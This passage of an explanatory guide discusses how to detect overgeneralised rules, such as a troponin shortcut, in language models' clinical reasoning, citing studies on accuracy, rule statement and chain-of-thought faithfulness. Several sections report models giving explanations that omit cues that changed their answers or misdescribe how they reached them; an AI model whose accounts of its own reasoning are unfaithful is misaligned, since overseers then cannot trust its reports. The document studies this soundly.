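Published error rates often count invented facts and wrong rules together. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 checked other models' reasoning about hospital patients and found hallucinations in 7.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 25.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Wu and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that the input or medical knowledge does not support. This definition covers both an invented ECG change and an overgeneralised rule such as "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack", so the rates don't measure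 how often a model had the wrong rule.

A doctor who reviewed a sample also noticed reasoning that treated a past illness as current. This could be a slip if it happens once, but if it happens with most patients, the model is probably following a rule that anything in the notes is still true.

### What accuracy hides

Whether a rule error lowers accuracy depends on which patients are in the test. The shortcut gives the right answer for 815 of the 1,000 illustrative patients described earlier, or 81.5%. It misses the 5 sick patients who have no elevation and wrongly flags the 180 who have an elevation but not the disease.

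Suppose whoever built the test left out the 180 benign elevations, perhaps because they seemed confusing. The shortcut would then give the right answer for 815 of the remaining 820 patients (99.4%), even though the model is the same.

Compare this with a model whose rule would get every patient right, but which makes a slip on 18.5% of them at random. It also scores 81.5% on the full population, and about the same on the narrower test. The two models look very different if each answers five times about every patient and the majority answer counts:

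| Illustrative model | All 1,000 patients | Without the 180 benign elevations | All 1,000, majority of five answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcut, no slips | 81.5% | 99.4% | 81.5% |
| Right rule, slips on 18.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 95.3% |

The model with the wrong rule scores 18 points higher on the narrower test than the model with the right rule. This is an extreme case of a problem that the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns about, which is that a benchmark built around exam accuracy may rank models in the wrong order for the tasks that matter clinically.

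Voting helps the second model because a majority of five is wrong only if at least three of the answers are. If slips are independent, the chance of this is

10 × 0.185³ × 0.815² + 5 × 0.185⁴ × 0.815 + 0.185⁵ ≈ 4.7%.

The model's errors therefore fall from about 185 to about 47 patients. The shortcut gives the same answer all five times, so its 185 errors remain.

A real model is unlikely to fit either description exactly. It might use the shortcut in only some of its answers, and voting can then raise the error rate. If it used the shortcut 60% of the time on patients with a benign elevation, and the right rule otherwise, the majority of five answers would be wrong for 68% of those patients. Slips can also repeat, for example if a badly formatted table leads the model to misread the same number every time. An error that survives voting is a reason to suspect the rule, but someone still has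 to check what the surviving errors have in common.

### The same accuracy with different rules

*Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) shows a similar contrast in real models, using sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which is strict enough for a program to check each step. Doctors score each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. A patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if the total rises by at least 2 points. The models read 24 hours of intensive-care measurements, forecast the next 24, calculated both totals and said whether the patient would develop sepsis.

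Staniek and colleagues scored derivation correctness and value correctness separately. Derivation correctness measures whether each written step follows from the one before it under the official rule, even if the numbers are wrong. Value correctness measures whether the numbers and the final answer match what happened to the patient.

Researchers compared a small Llama model trained on 15,000 worked cases with a much larger one that had only the definition and one example in its prompt.

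| | Small model, trained on worked cases | Large model, definition and one example |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current breathing score follows from the measurements | 99.5% | 30.2% |
| Sepsis answer follows from the steps before it | 100% | 90.9% |
| Forecast total score is correct | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Final answer is correct | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Share of sepsis cases detected | 26.3% | 11.8% |

The final accuracies are only a point apart, but the small model applied the definition almost perfectly and the large one often did not. The small model's wrong answers came from its forecasts. For instance, it predicted urine output to within 5% only 13.3% of the time. Its rule was sound even when its answers were wrong, and the errors were not slips, because nobody can know tomorrow's measurements from today's chart.

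Another reason accuracy was a poor measure here is that only 7.33% of the test patients had sepsis. The rule "nobody develops sepsis" would therefore have scored 92.7%, more than any model in the study.

A low derivation score does not prove that the model had the wrong rule. The large model may have known the thresholds for the breathing score but made a mistake in the division that comes before them. The derivation score counts a wrong rule and a division mistake alike as a step that does not follow, so telling them apart still requires looking for a pattern across patients.

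The study also tested exceptions. In artificial cases, for example, the models had to ignore the kidney score if the patient already had chronic kidney disease, an exception that resembles the condition missing from the troponin shortcut. The trained model applied such exceptions perfectly when adding up the scores, even for diagnosis codes it had not seen in training. A model can therefore learn a rule together with its exceptions, at least from thousands of cases that spell them out, which is far more evidence than six patients in a prompt provide.

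### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) contains an early measurement of how often right answers come with faulty reasoning. The model was GPT-4, now long obsolete, and the prompt contained two solved cases with rationales. Two doctors checked 100 of the model's rationales for exam questions for false logic or inaccuracies, without seeing the question or knowing whether the answer was right. They found faults in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

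GPT-4 got 78% of the whole test right with this prompt. Assuming, for illustration, that the same rate held for the 100 rationales, 78 would have accompanied right answers and 22 wrong ones. About 14 rationales in each group would be flawed (18% of the 78 and 65% of the 22). About half of the flawed rationales would therefore accompany right answers, and anyone who investigated only the wrong answers would miss them.

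The same illustration shows that reading the reasoning is useful. An answer with a flawed rationale would be right about half the time, and one with a clean rationale about 89% of the time.

Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 faults per right answer, but if 18% of right answers had at least one fault, the average would be at least 0.18, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The doctors may also have missed faults because they did not see the patient's case, so they could not have noticed a test result that GPT-4 had made up or a kidney disease that it had left out.

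Pungitore and colleagues searched responses with both right and wrong answers for explanation correctness errors, in which a conclusion does not follow from its premise. For two other types of error, they collected 80 cases that the model had sorted correctly. A restoration error is a mistake that the model later corrects without acknowledging it. An unfaithful shortcut error is an illogical justification that the model presents as if it were sound. They found all three types of error in all three models.

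The troponin shortcut in patient A's case would probably count as an explanation correctness error. But the two reviewers often disagreed about which responses contained an error, even though they had helped design the categories, so the study is better evidence that such errors exist than of how common they are.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning. It pairs each of 6,500 questions with one correct chain of reasoning and one with planted errors, and doctors checked the labels. One faulty chain includes an invented blood test result and relies on it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour.

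The benchmark has 14 types of error, and the troponin shortcut could fall under several of them, including ignoring the patient's context, skipping a prerequisite and dismissing alternatives. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4 (since superseded), scored 75.4% on a measure that rewards finding faulty steps and penalises false alarms. A small model trained on the benchmark's data scored 86.6%, but it found only 53.4% of the steps with a missing prerequisite, compared with 97.5% of those with an altered number. This suggests that shortcuts will be hard to detect, because a shortcut is a rule with a missing condition, whereas a wrong number appears in the text and can be checked.

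Zheng and colleagues also had four leading models judge the same steps five times. Combining the five judgements, by majority vote or averaging, raised their scores by at most 0.87 percentage points, so the models apparently repeated most of their mistakes, unlike the independent slips in the calculation above. On 700 harder cases, where the planted errors were mild and left the answer unchanged, eight of nine leading models did worse than on the full test, by 1.5 points on average. All of these errors were planted, however, and errors that models make on their own may be easier or harder to find.

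People can miss such faults too. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, includes a prompt for producing flawed reasoning that ends in the correct diagnosis. The prompt specifies three or four logical errors, such as confusing correlation with causation, subtle enough that detecting them requires medical expertise. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a case that a human annotator had marked as correct, although the model had drawn a confident conclusion from too little evidence. A simple automatic check for missing information caught the error. This fits a familiar problem with marking, that a correct conclusion makes the steps before it look better, though the experiment used only 20 fictional patients.

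Scoring schemes can have the same bias. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores the validity of reasoning from 1 to 5. A response gets a 3 if it is mostly defensible and its one or two questionable inferences do not materially change the main conclusion. It gets a 1 if a fundamental error invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment. The sentence "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" could get a 3 for patient A and a 1 for the kidney patient. These scores are reasonable for judging how dangerous a single response is, but they are a poor record of which rule the model used.

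*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes closer to what is needed because it assesses six stages of reasoning separately. One stage covers whether the model judged correctly that a piece of evidence applies to the patient. Another covers calculation, so an arithmetic slip and a misapplied rule would lower different scores.

### When a wrong rule does no harm

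A wrong rule sometimes does no harm if it gives a hospital the right answers. Doctors routinely use simplified rules, and the troponin shortcut has the advantage of needing only one blood sample. If every patient resembled the 820 in the narrower test, replacing the shortcut would improve accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The argument depends on the omitted patients staying away. Write *b* for the share of patients with a benign elevation in the place where the hospital uses the model, and suppose the other patients are like the 820. The shortcut's accuracy is then

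0.994 × (1 − *b*).

This gives 81.5% when *b* is 18%, as in the full population, and about 60% when *b* is 40%. For patients with chronic kidney disease, we can start from a measured figure, the 26.6% who had elevated troponin in the national study mentioned earlier. If a clinic used the shortcut to check such patients before surgery and none of them was having a heart attack, it would wrongly report heart attacks in more than a quarter of them.

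The hospital could instead send all its kidney patients to a doctor and use the model for everyone else. This would help, but benign elevations have many other causes, some of them still undiagnosed when the blood sample arrives. The hospital can't estimate *b* from the test that produced the 99.4%, because that test left out these patients. The person who wrote the prompt may well have chosen the test cases too, and overlooked the same patients both times. The hospital has to estimate *b* from its own records, and without that estimate it has no good reason to expect anything close to 99.4%.

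## Finding the rule in what the model writes

If a test leaves out the kidney patients, its score cannot reveal the troponin shortcut. The model's reasoning about patient A still might, because a model that uses the shortcut may write it down there. A reader can find a rule in three forms:

- An explicit rule is a general statement in the reasoning, such as "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack".
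- An implied rule is one that a step needs in order to follow. "Troponin is high, therefore this is a heart attack" is about one patient, but the conclusion only follows if high troponin means a heart attack in general.
- A requested rule is what the model writes when someone asks which rule it uses.

Arguments with a missing premise are common, and logicians call them enthymemes. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), which describes software that fills in such premises, warns that some of them are trivial. The narrowest premise that completes the troponin step is "if this patient's troponin is high, this patient is having a heart attack", which only repeats the step. The broadest is that any elevated marker means disease. A sensible compromise is to write down the narrowest rule that would also apply to other patients.

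The easiest way to get a rule from a model is to ask for it, but the rule it states can be a poor guide to how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model relied in part on something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying. A model that uses the troponin shortcut could likewise recite the cardiologists' definition when asked.

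### A reading procedure

The following procedure collects explicit and implied rules:

1. Gather the model's reasoning on many cases, including those it got right.
2. Mark each step that goes from a finding to a conclusion.
3. Write out the general rule that the step needs, after allowing for what earlier steps established.
4. Count the cases in which each rule appears.
5. Note which exceptions the reasoning never considers.
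6. Compare the rule with the guideline.
7. Write down what the rule predicts for new cases before seeing the model's answers to them.

People who check a model's reasoning often skip the cases where its answer was right. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) studied DeepSeek R1's reasoning on 100 medical exam questions. R1 got 93 right, and the error analysis covered only the other seven. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can miss. It checked 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step.

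Reading a handful of cases is not enough to find the shortcut reliably. If a model writes it down in 10% of cases (an illustrative figure), someone who reads three cases has a 27% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone who reads twenty has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20).

Writing out the missing rule takes the most judgement, and *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) automates it. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model proposes the missing premise. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", it adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Given "troponin is high, therefore this is a heart attack", it should propose something close to the shortcut rule that high troponin means a heart attack.

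The solver checks only whether a premise supports the step without contradicting earlier ones, not whether the premise is true. Feng and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge the premises too. On biomedical questions, it rated 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable but only 81% necessary, so a person using such a tool should check that a step needs the rule before counting it. The system validated the whole chain of reasoning for only 25% of these questions.

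*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a simpler prompt, which asks a model to list the earlier steps that each step relies on. The list cannot include a rule the model never wrote down, so if the listed steps are not enough to support the conclusion, the model may have relied on such a rule.

A search for missing exceptions can adapt the test used in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), where clinicians labelled a segment of a model's reasoning correct only if it left out no important qualification that would change the interpretation. However, they judged each segment in the context of its case, so the troponin shortcut could be labelled correct in patient A's case. Someone looking for a faulty rule should ask whether the missing qualification would matter for any patient the model might be asked about.

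Omissions like this seem to be common. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) compared models' reasoning with doctors' reasoning in published case reports. The best model, DeepSeek R1, covered 64.2% of the doctors' steps. Models often left out alternative diagnoses, or findings that counted against a common diagnosis. One small medical model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever without discussing the patient's rash. The doctors had rejected that diagnosis because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened with each spike of fever.

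### Three worked examples

All three traces below are invented, with the same upper limit of 20 ng/L as before.

| Patient (illustrative) | The model's reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A: troponin 60, then 240, new ischaemic ECG changes | "Troponin is three times the upper limit. Elevated troponin indicates a heart attack." | Heart attack (right) |
| Sepsis patient: troponin 70, then 95, no sign of ischaemia | "The patient has a fever and low blood pressure. Troponin is high at 70, therefore this is a heart attack." | Heart attack (wrong) |
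| Kidney patient: troponin 80, then 82, no sign of ischaemia | "The patient has chronic kidney disease, which can raise troponin. Troponin is four times the upper limit, so this is a heart attack." | Heart attack (wrong) |

The model writes out the shortcut as a rule in its reasoning about patient A. The rule is only implied in its reasoning about the sepsis patient, because the high troponin is the only thing before the "therefore" that supports a heart attack.

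The kidney patient's reasoning is less straightforward. If kidney disease can raise troponin, a high level alone does not establish a heart attack, so the last step needs further justification. The model may be treating kidney disease as irrelevant, or it may be assuming that four times the limit is too high for kidney disease to explain. Either way, the reader should record the exception as mentioned but not used. A keyword search for "kidney" would wrongly count the exception as used.

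The shortcut therefore fits all three traces, which makes a slip an unlikely explanation. But so does the rule that troponin of at least three times the limit means a heart attack, because the values were 60, 70 and 80. The guideline requires both a change in troponin between samples and evidence of ischaemia, but the model does not consider either in any of the traces, even for Patient A, who met both conditions.

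The reader can now write down what each rule predicts for new patients:

| New patient (illustrative) | Any elevation means heart attack | Three times the limit means heart attack | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, troponin steady at 30, no sign of ischaemia | Heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack |
| Kidney disease, troponin steady at 100, no sign of ischaemia | Heart attack | Heart attack | No heart attack |
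| Chest pain, new ischaemic ECG changes, troponin rising from 25 to 50 | Heart attack | No heart attack | Heart attack |

Each candidate rule predicts a different set of answers for these patients, so the model's answers can help confirm or reject it. Writing down the predictions before seeing the model's answers stops the reader from adjusting a favourite rule to fit them.

The rule can be harder to identify in real reasoning. One of R1's seven wrong answers concerned porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease in which sunlight makes the skin blister. The usual first treatment is phlebotomy, which removes blood and the iron in it. R1 chose the drug hydroxychloroquine instead, largely because the patient had a normal level of ferritin, a blood marker of iron stores. Moëll and colleagues describe the fault in two ways. They write that R1 equated ferritin with the body's total iron, which is a biomarker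 error much like the troponin shortcut. They also point out that phlebotomy can work even when iron stores are normal, which is a fact about treatment. A single case can't show which of these R1 had wrong. One test would be to give R1 a case in which the patient has normal ferritin but a biopsy shows excess iron in the liver. If R1 still chose the drug because of the ferritin, that would point to the biomarker error.

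### How often models can state what they learned

Asking a model for its rule is useful only if models can describe rules they have learned from examples. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, using the ArticulateRules dataset. They did most of the work by June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

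The dataset has 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each prompt showed the model short strings of words, each labelled true or false. In one task the model had to label a new string, and in another it had to state the rule in its own words.

To grade the stated rule, the researchers first had to know which rule the model was using. They therefore also tested it on strings altered in ways that the examples in the prompt had not shown, known as out-of-distribution inputs. For the rule "contains the word 'paris'", for example, they replaced "paris" with "parisian". A model that matches only part of the word would get this wrong. They then took the three types of rule that each model had labelled best:

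| Model | Correct labels, ordinary strings | Correct labels, altered strings | Correct statements of the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3 model) | 94% | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 72% |

Curie's low score on altered strings suggests that it had not quite learned the rules, so it may have had no correct rule to state. GPT-3 is a clearer case because it labelled strings well but rarely stated the rule. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 further on ten types of rule until, for each type, it labelled over 90% of ordinary and altered strings correctly. It stated the rule correctly in 0 of 200 attempts. After more training on correct explanations of other rules, it had some success with only three of the ten types.

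GPT-4's 72% was a large improvement, but Sherburn and colleagues caution that a correct statement of the rule may only be a likely continuation of the prompt. The model sees labelled examples when it writes the rule, so it could work out the rule from them without describing how it labels strings.

A stated rule can be wrong about the task and still describe the model's behaviour well. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, GPT-4 stated a rule about coloured shapes and then labelled new shapes. On the simpler problems, its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44.1% of the time, but its labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time. The second figure matters more for finding a model's faulty rule. However, GPT-4 wrote each rule before the labels, so it may have followed the rule because it had just written it. Asking for the rule also lowered accuracy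 on the last quarter of the shapes from 98.7% to 93.4%.

Exceptions seem especially hard to state. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models transcripts of games and asked for the rules. Most models stated the ordinary rules correctly over 90% of the time but did much worse on special rules that the researchers added. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

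One of the wrong answers was a clear overgeneralisation. In one version of poker, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. OpenAI's o3 wrote that the hand with more distinct ranks wins, which would also let any five unmatched cards beat a pair.

A newer benchmark, *Hero's Journey* by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), compares what models write about a rule with how well they act on it. In a text adventure, the model must infer from earlier episodes which weapon defeats which guardian, or which steps a quest requires. Some rules have exceptions. For example, a guardian's class may determine which weapon defeats it, unless the guardian has one particular role.

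The benchmark scores the model's statement of the rule from 0 to 2. It scores actions by multiplying the success rate by efficiency, which for a success on attempt *t* out of a budget of *n* is

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

A success on the first attempt scores 1 and a success on the last scores 0. Success on the third of nine attempts scores only 0.25, because a model could succeed by then through trial and error.

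Across 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation between stating the rules and acting efficiently was 0.54. It was 0.72 on tasks about choosing an item and 0.36 on tasks about finding the right steps, where it could be due to chance. For humans it was 0.85, though only seven people took part. These correlations are between average scores, so they don't show that a model used the rule it stated in any particular episode.

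Some models acted fairly efficiently but stated almost no correct rules. Zheng, Misra and colleagues think these models sometimes copied an item from the earlier episodes. A model that cannot state a rule may therefore not have learned a general one.

### What silence shows

Models can also follow a pattern in the examples without mentioning it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square beside the right option in each of several easy solved questions, then beside an option that could be wrong in a harder question. If the model switched to the marked option, a second model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the square's influence, which required more than mentioning the square.

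When a cue changed their answer, the reasoning versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini acknowledged it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. The best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 3% of the time. In a variant where one of the solved examples had a wrong label, the Gemini reasoning model acknowledged the label's influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model. Telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

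Some of the reasoning that didn't mention the cue was probably accurate. Models changed their answers 1–5% of the time for no particular reason, while the cues typically changed 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers, so a minority of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue.

A model may leave a cue out of its explanation whether or not the cue affected its answer, so the omission reveals little. In a medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three solved exam questions in which the answer was always B. This pattern had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B on only 1–2% of new questions, and none of their explanations mentioned the pattern. When the study replaced the examples with a hint that named a wrong option, the models followed the hint 74–85% of the time. Claude acknowledged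 the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Acknowledgement also depends on the type of cue. In *Lie to Me* (2026), acknowledgement rates ranged from 35.5% for a hint based on social pressure to 79.4% for one that involved breaking rules. That comparison left out visual patterns like the black square. Where the troponin shortcut would fall is hard to say, because a model has no obvious reason to leave out a respectable-sounding medical claim but may skip it as too obvious to write.

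A calculation shows why a mention and a silence deserve different weight. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is using the shortcut. Suppose also that a model using it writes it down 25% of the time, and a model not using it does so 2% of the time. (These figures are illustrative.) A mention raises the chance to 93%, because

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93.

A trace that doesn't mention the rule lowers the probability that the model learned it only to 43%, since 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.98) ≈ 0.43. Ten such traces would lower it to about 6% if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a model that omits a rule once is likely to omit it again. A stated rule is therefore a good lead to follow up, but a model that never states the rule may still have learned it.

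### False alarms

The 2% in that calculation may be far too low. Doctors could write "troponin is elevated, so this is a heart attack" about patient A as shorthand, while keeping the ECG and the second sample in mind. If a model with the right rule used such shorthand 20% of the time, a mention would raise the chance that the model had learned the overgeneralised rule from 50% to only 56%. Cases where an exception applies are more informative, because the shorthand leads to the wrong answer in those cases.

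In long reasoning, a model can also raise an idea and then drop it. It might write "high troponin could mean a heart attack, but the level is steady" before settling on chronic injury. When Yeadon and colleagues labelled physics solutions, they did not count an approach as an error if the model tested and abandoned it, but they did count false claims made along the way. A reader looking for shortcuts should check whether the model's conclusion depends on the rule.

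Readers may disagree about where a solution goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. At least two people should extract the rules separately and compare their lists before counting how often each rule recurs.

Hiding the correct answer also helps, at least with model readers. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the solutions. Giving them the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but brought no detectable improvement when the answer was right and the reasoning contained an error, which is the case that matters most here.

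In a second experiment with seven of these models, the researchers presented the wrong answer from a flawed solution as the correct one. The share of flawed solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 points. When the researchers presented a wrong answer alongside flawless reasoning, flagging rose by 58 points, and the models usually marked a middle step as the error. The models were apparently checking whether the answers matched, then looking for an error if they didn't.

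People have a different weakness. They are poor at telling which earlier sentence influenced a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems. For each marked step, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had found the answer by deleting each sentence in turn and letting the model write the step again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

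In one example, the marked step was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the step. Deleting the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence giving the length of each sprint, did not, perhaps because the question contained the same number. A reader of the troponin traces can fairly report that the shortcut is in the text and that a step depends on it, but would need experiments to tell whether it influenced the answer.

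### When only a summary is available

Many commercial products do not show the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only a summary, as a safety measure. Google's Vertex AI shows the full reasoning in its console, but programs that call it receive only an encoded signature. Anthropic's interface has settings that return a summary or leave the reasoning out.

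Some parts of the procedure are unreliable when applied to a summary of the reasoning. The model that writes the summary may drop the sentence about kidney disease, making it look as if the reasoning never considered that exception. It may also shorten "troponin is rising and the ECG has changed, so this is a heart attack" to "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack", which introduces a shortcut that the reasoning did not contain. An explicit rule in a summary is still worth testing, but counts of missing exceptions are weak evidence of what the reasoning left out.

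If a commercial model hides its reasoning, the reader can ask it to include its reasons in the visible answer, but this is a separate explanation and may differ from the hidden reasoning. Reading the reasoning that a model such as DeepSeek R1 shows on the same prompt can suggest which shortcuts the examples allow. It can't show that the commercial model uses them, because two models can learn different rules from the same examples.

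## What it means for a stated rule to drive a prediction

Suppose a reader has found "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" in a model's reasoning about several patients. Saying that this rule drives the model's answers could mean three different things:

- Fit: the rule describes the model's answers across many cases.
- Influence: the written rule helps to cause the answer, so the model would sometimes answer differently without it.
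- Mechanism: the network computes something that matches the rule, such as a comparison between the troponin value and the upper limit.

Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

### Three hypothetical models

A model can give mostly the same answers as the shortcut just by comparing patients. It could find the patient in the prompt whose troponin on arrival is closest to the new patient's and copy that patient's answer. The heart attack patients arrived with 45, 60 and 90 ng/L and the others with 5, 6 and 8, so this model would answer "heart attack" for anyone above 26.5, halfway between 8 and 45. The shortcut, with its limit of 20, gives the same answer for everyone except patients between 20 and 26.5, but this model never compares a troponin level with 20. If it writes the rule only after choosing an answer, the written rule doesn't affect the answer either.

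A stated rule can influence a model's answer even if it describes the model's answers badly and nothing in the network resembles it. Suppose a model always gives the last diagnosis named in its reasoning. It writes out the cardiologists' definition for most patients, but for one in fifty it writes the shortcut, which changes the answer to "heart attack". The sentence "dizziness indicates a heart attack" would have had the same effect, because it names the same diagnosis.

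A network could also compute the rule without using the result. It might compare troponin with the limit, but a later stage that uses the second sample and the ECG would override the comparison whenever they conflict. The answers would then follow the cardiologists' definition, and deleting the shortcut from the text would not change them. As Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would Falsify It?*, finding a variable inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

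If a reader only wants to predict a model's errors, it is enough for the stated rule to match the model's answers, even if it doesn't cause them. For example, a hospital that knows the model answers "heart attack" for every patient with high troponin can send those patients to a doctor.

Repair usually requires the stated rule to influence the prediction. Otherwise, a program that deletes the faulty sentence and lets the model continue will not help. If the author adds a counterexample to the prompt, the effect depends on how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the new example is the kidney patient, with a steady troponin of 80 and the answer "no heart attack". A model that had inferred the shortcut might drop it for everyone. A model that copies the answer from the closest patient would change its answers only between 70 and 85. It would still answer "heart attack" for a kidney patient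 with a steady 100, because the closest example is patient C at 90. The repair would also add an error, because the model would now miss a real heart attack in someone who arrived with 75.

Whether we can trust the model with patients unlike any tested so far also depends on the mechanism, because a rule that matches its predictions for one group may not match them for the next. Even a small change to a case can make a model depart from its stated rule. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

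### From the text to the diagnosis

A reader who finds a faulty rule in the text and reports that the model uses it is relying on three premises:

1. The reasoning states the rule.
2. The rule it states is the rule the model learned.
3. The rule the model learned is the one it uses to answer.

Doubts about these premises add up. If a reader is, for example, 95% sure of the first, 70% sure of the second given the first, and 70% sure of the third given both, the probability that all three are true is only 47%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false. For instance, the model might have learned nothing from the six patients and still use a shortcut it picked up in pretraining.

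Checking that the reasoning states the rule mostly takes careful reading, but ordinary wording can be ambiguous. "Elevated troponin" could mean above the laboratory's limit or far above it. Asking the model to also write a formula, such as "troponin > 20", removes the ambiguity and lets a program apply the formula to any patient. However, the model writes the formula in response to a separate request, so it may differ from the rule in the original reasoning. A model can also state different rules on different runs, so a single trace is weak evidence even that the model consistently states the rule.

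### Right answers without the right rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can apply a rule can also state it. The models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful. A typical problem showed five short lists of digits and what each turned into. For example, [3, 3, 7] became [10, 10, 7], because the rule replaced each of the first two numbers with the sum of the last two. The model had to state the rule in one task and transform a new list in another.

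With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o transformed 68% of the new lists correctly but stated only 41% of the rules. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 79% and 44%. New lists might be easier to guess than rules, so the researchers altered one example in each prompt to break the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters both in transforming lists and in stating rules, which suggests that it depended on the examples equally in both tasks.

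Li and colleagues think the models relied on similar examples instead of a rule. With lists of five numbers and five randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o got 66% of the new lists right. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and fell to 49% when every number was further away. A model that had solved one list could solve over 90% of the lists right next to it, but its accuracy dropped for lists further away.

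This resembles the hypothetical model that copies the closest patient, but copying can't fully explain it. Copying a distant example's result would rarely give five correct numbers, yet GPT-4o still got all five right about half the time. Similar examples might also make the rule easier to work out. Li and colleagues compared the stated rule with the true rule, so their results don't rule out that a model used the wrong rule it stated and still got some lists right.

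*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compared the rules stated by four older open models with the models' own predictions. Each prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to exclude every rule but one. The models predicted directly which of two labels each new case had, and they also stated a rule, which gave a second set of answers to the same cases. For 32–39% of the cases that the models predicted correctly, the stated rule gave the wrong label, contradicting the prediction. The models did much better when the prompt gave them the true rule, so difficulty in applying rules does not fully explain these contradictions.

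The stated rules systematically included too many attributes, typically listing about seven when the true rule used at most three or four. A model with this tendency might include kidney function and the second blood sample in its stated rule for heart attacks even though its answers depended on neither. A reader checking that rule for missing exceptions would find none and be falsely reassured.

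After extra training, a model can state rules well but fail to use them. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model only to state rules, it stated 96% of them correctly, but its accuracy at predicting labels fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. However, this training may have damaged its ability to answer any other kind of question. When trained on both tasks together, the model correctly stated 97% of the rules and predicted 98% of the labels, so the gap is not inevitable.

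A model can also use a rule without stating it. The GPT-3 version that labelled strings well, for example, never stated its rule. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the extra training in effect attached a simple classifier to the end of the network. The model would then have had no way to describe what the classifier did.

Newer models show some signs of learning the rule. In *Hero's Journey*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues varied how much relevant evidence GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B saw. On several tasks, the models' efficiency rose until the earlier episodes were just enough to determine the rule, then levelled off, as expected if they were inferring it. But on a task where a guardian's class decided which of two rules applied, efficiency peaked while the evidence was still insufficient and then fell, matching the success rate of guessing among the items seen so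 far. The same model may therefore infer a rule on one task and copy earlier items on another.

### Points on a plane

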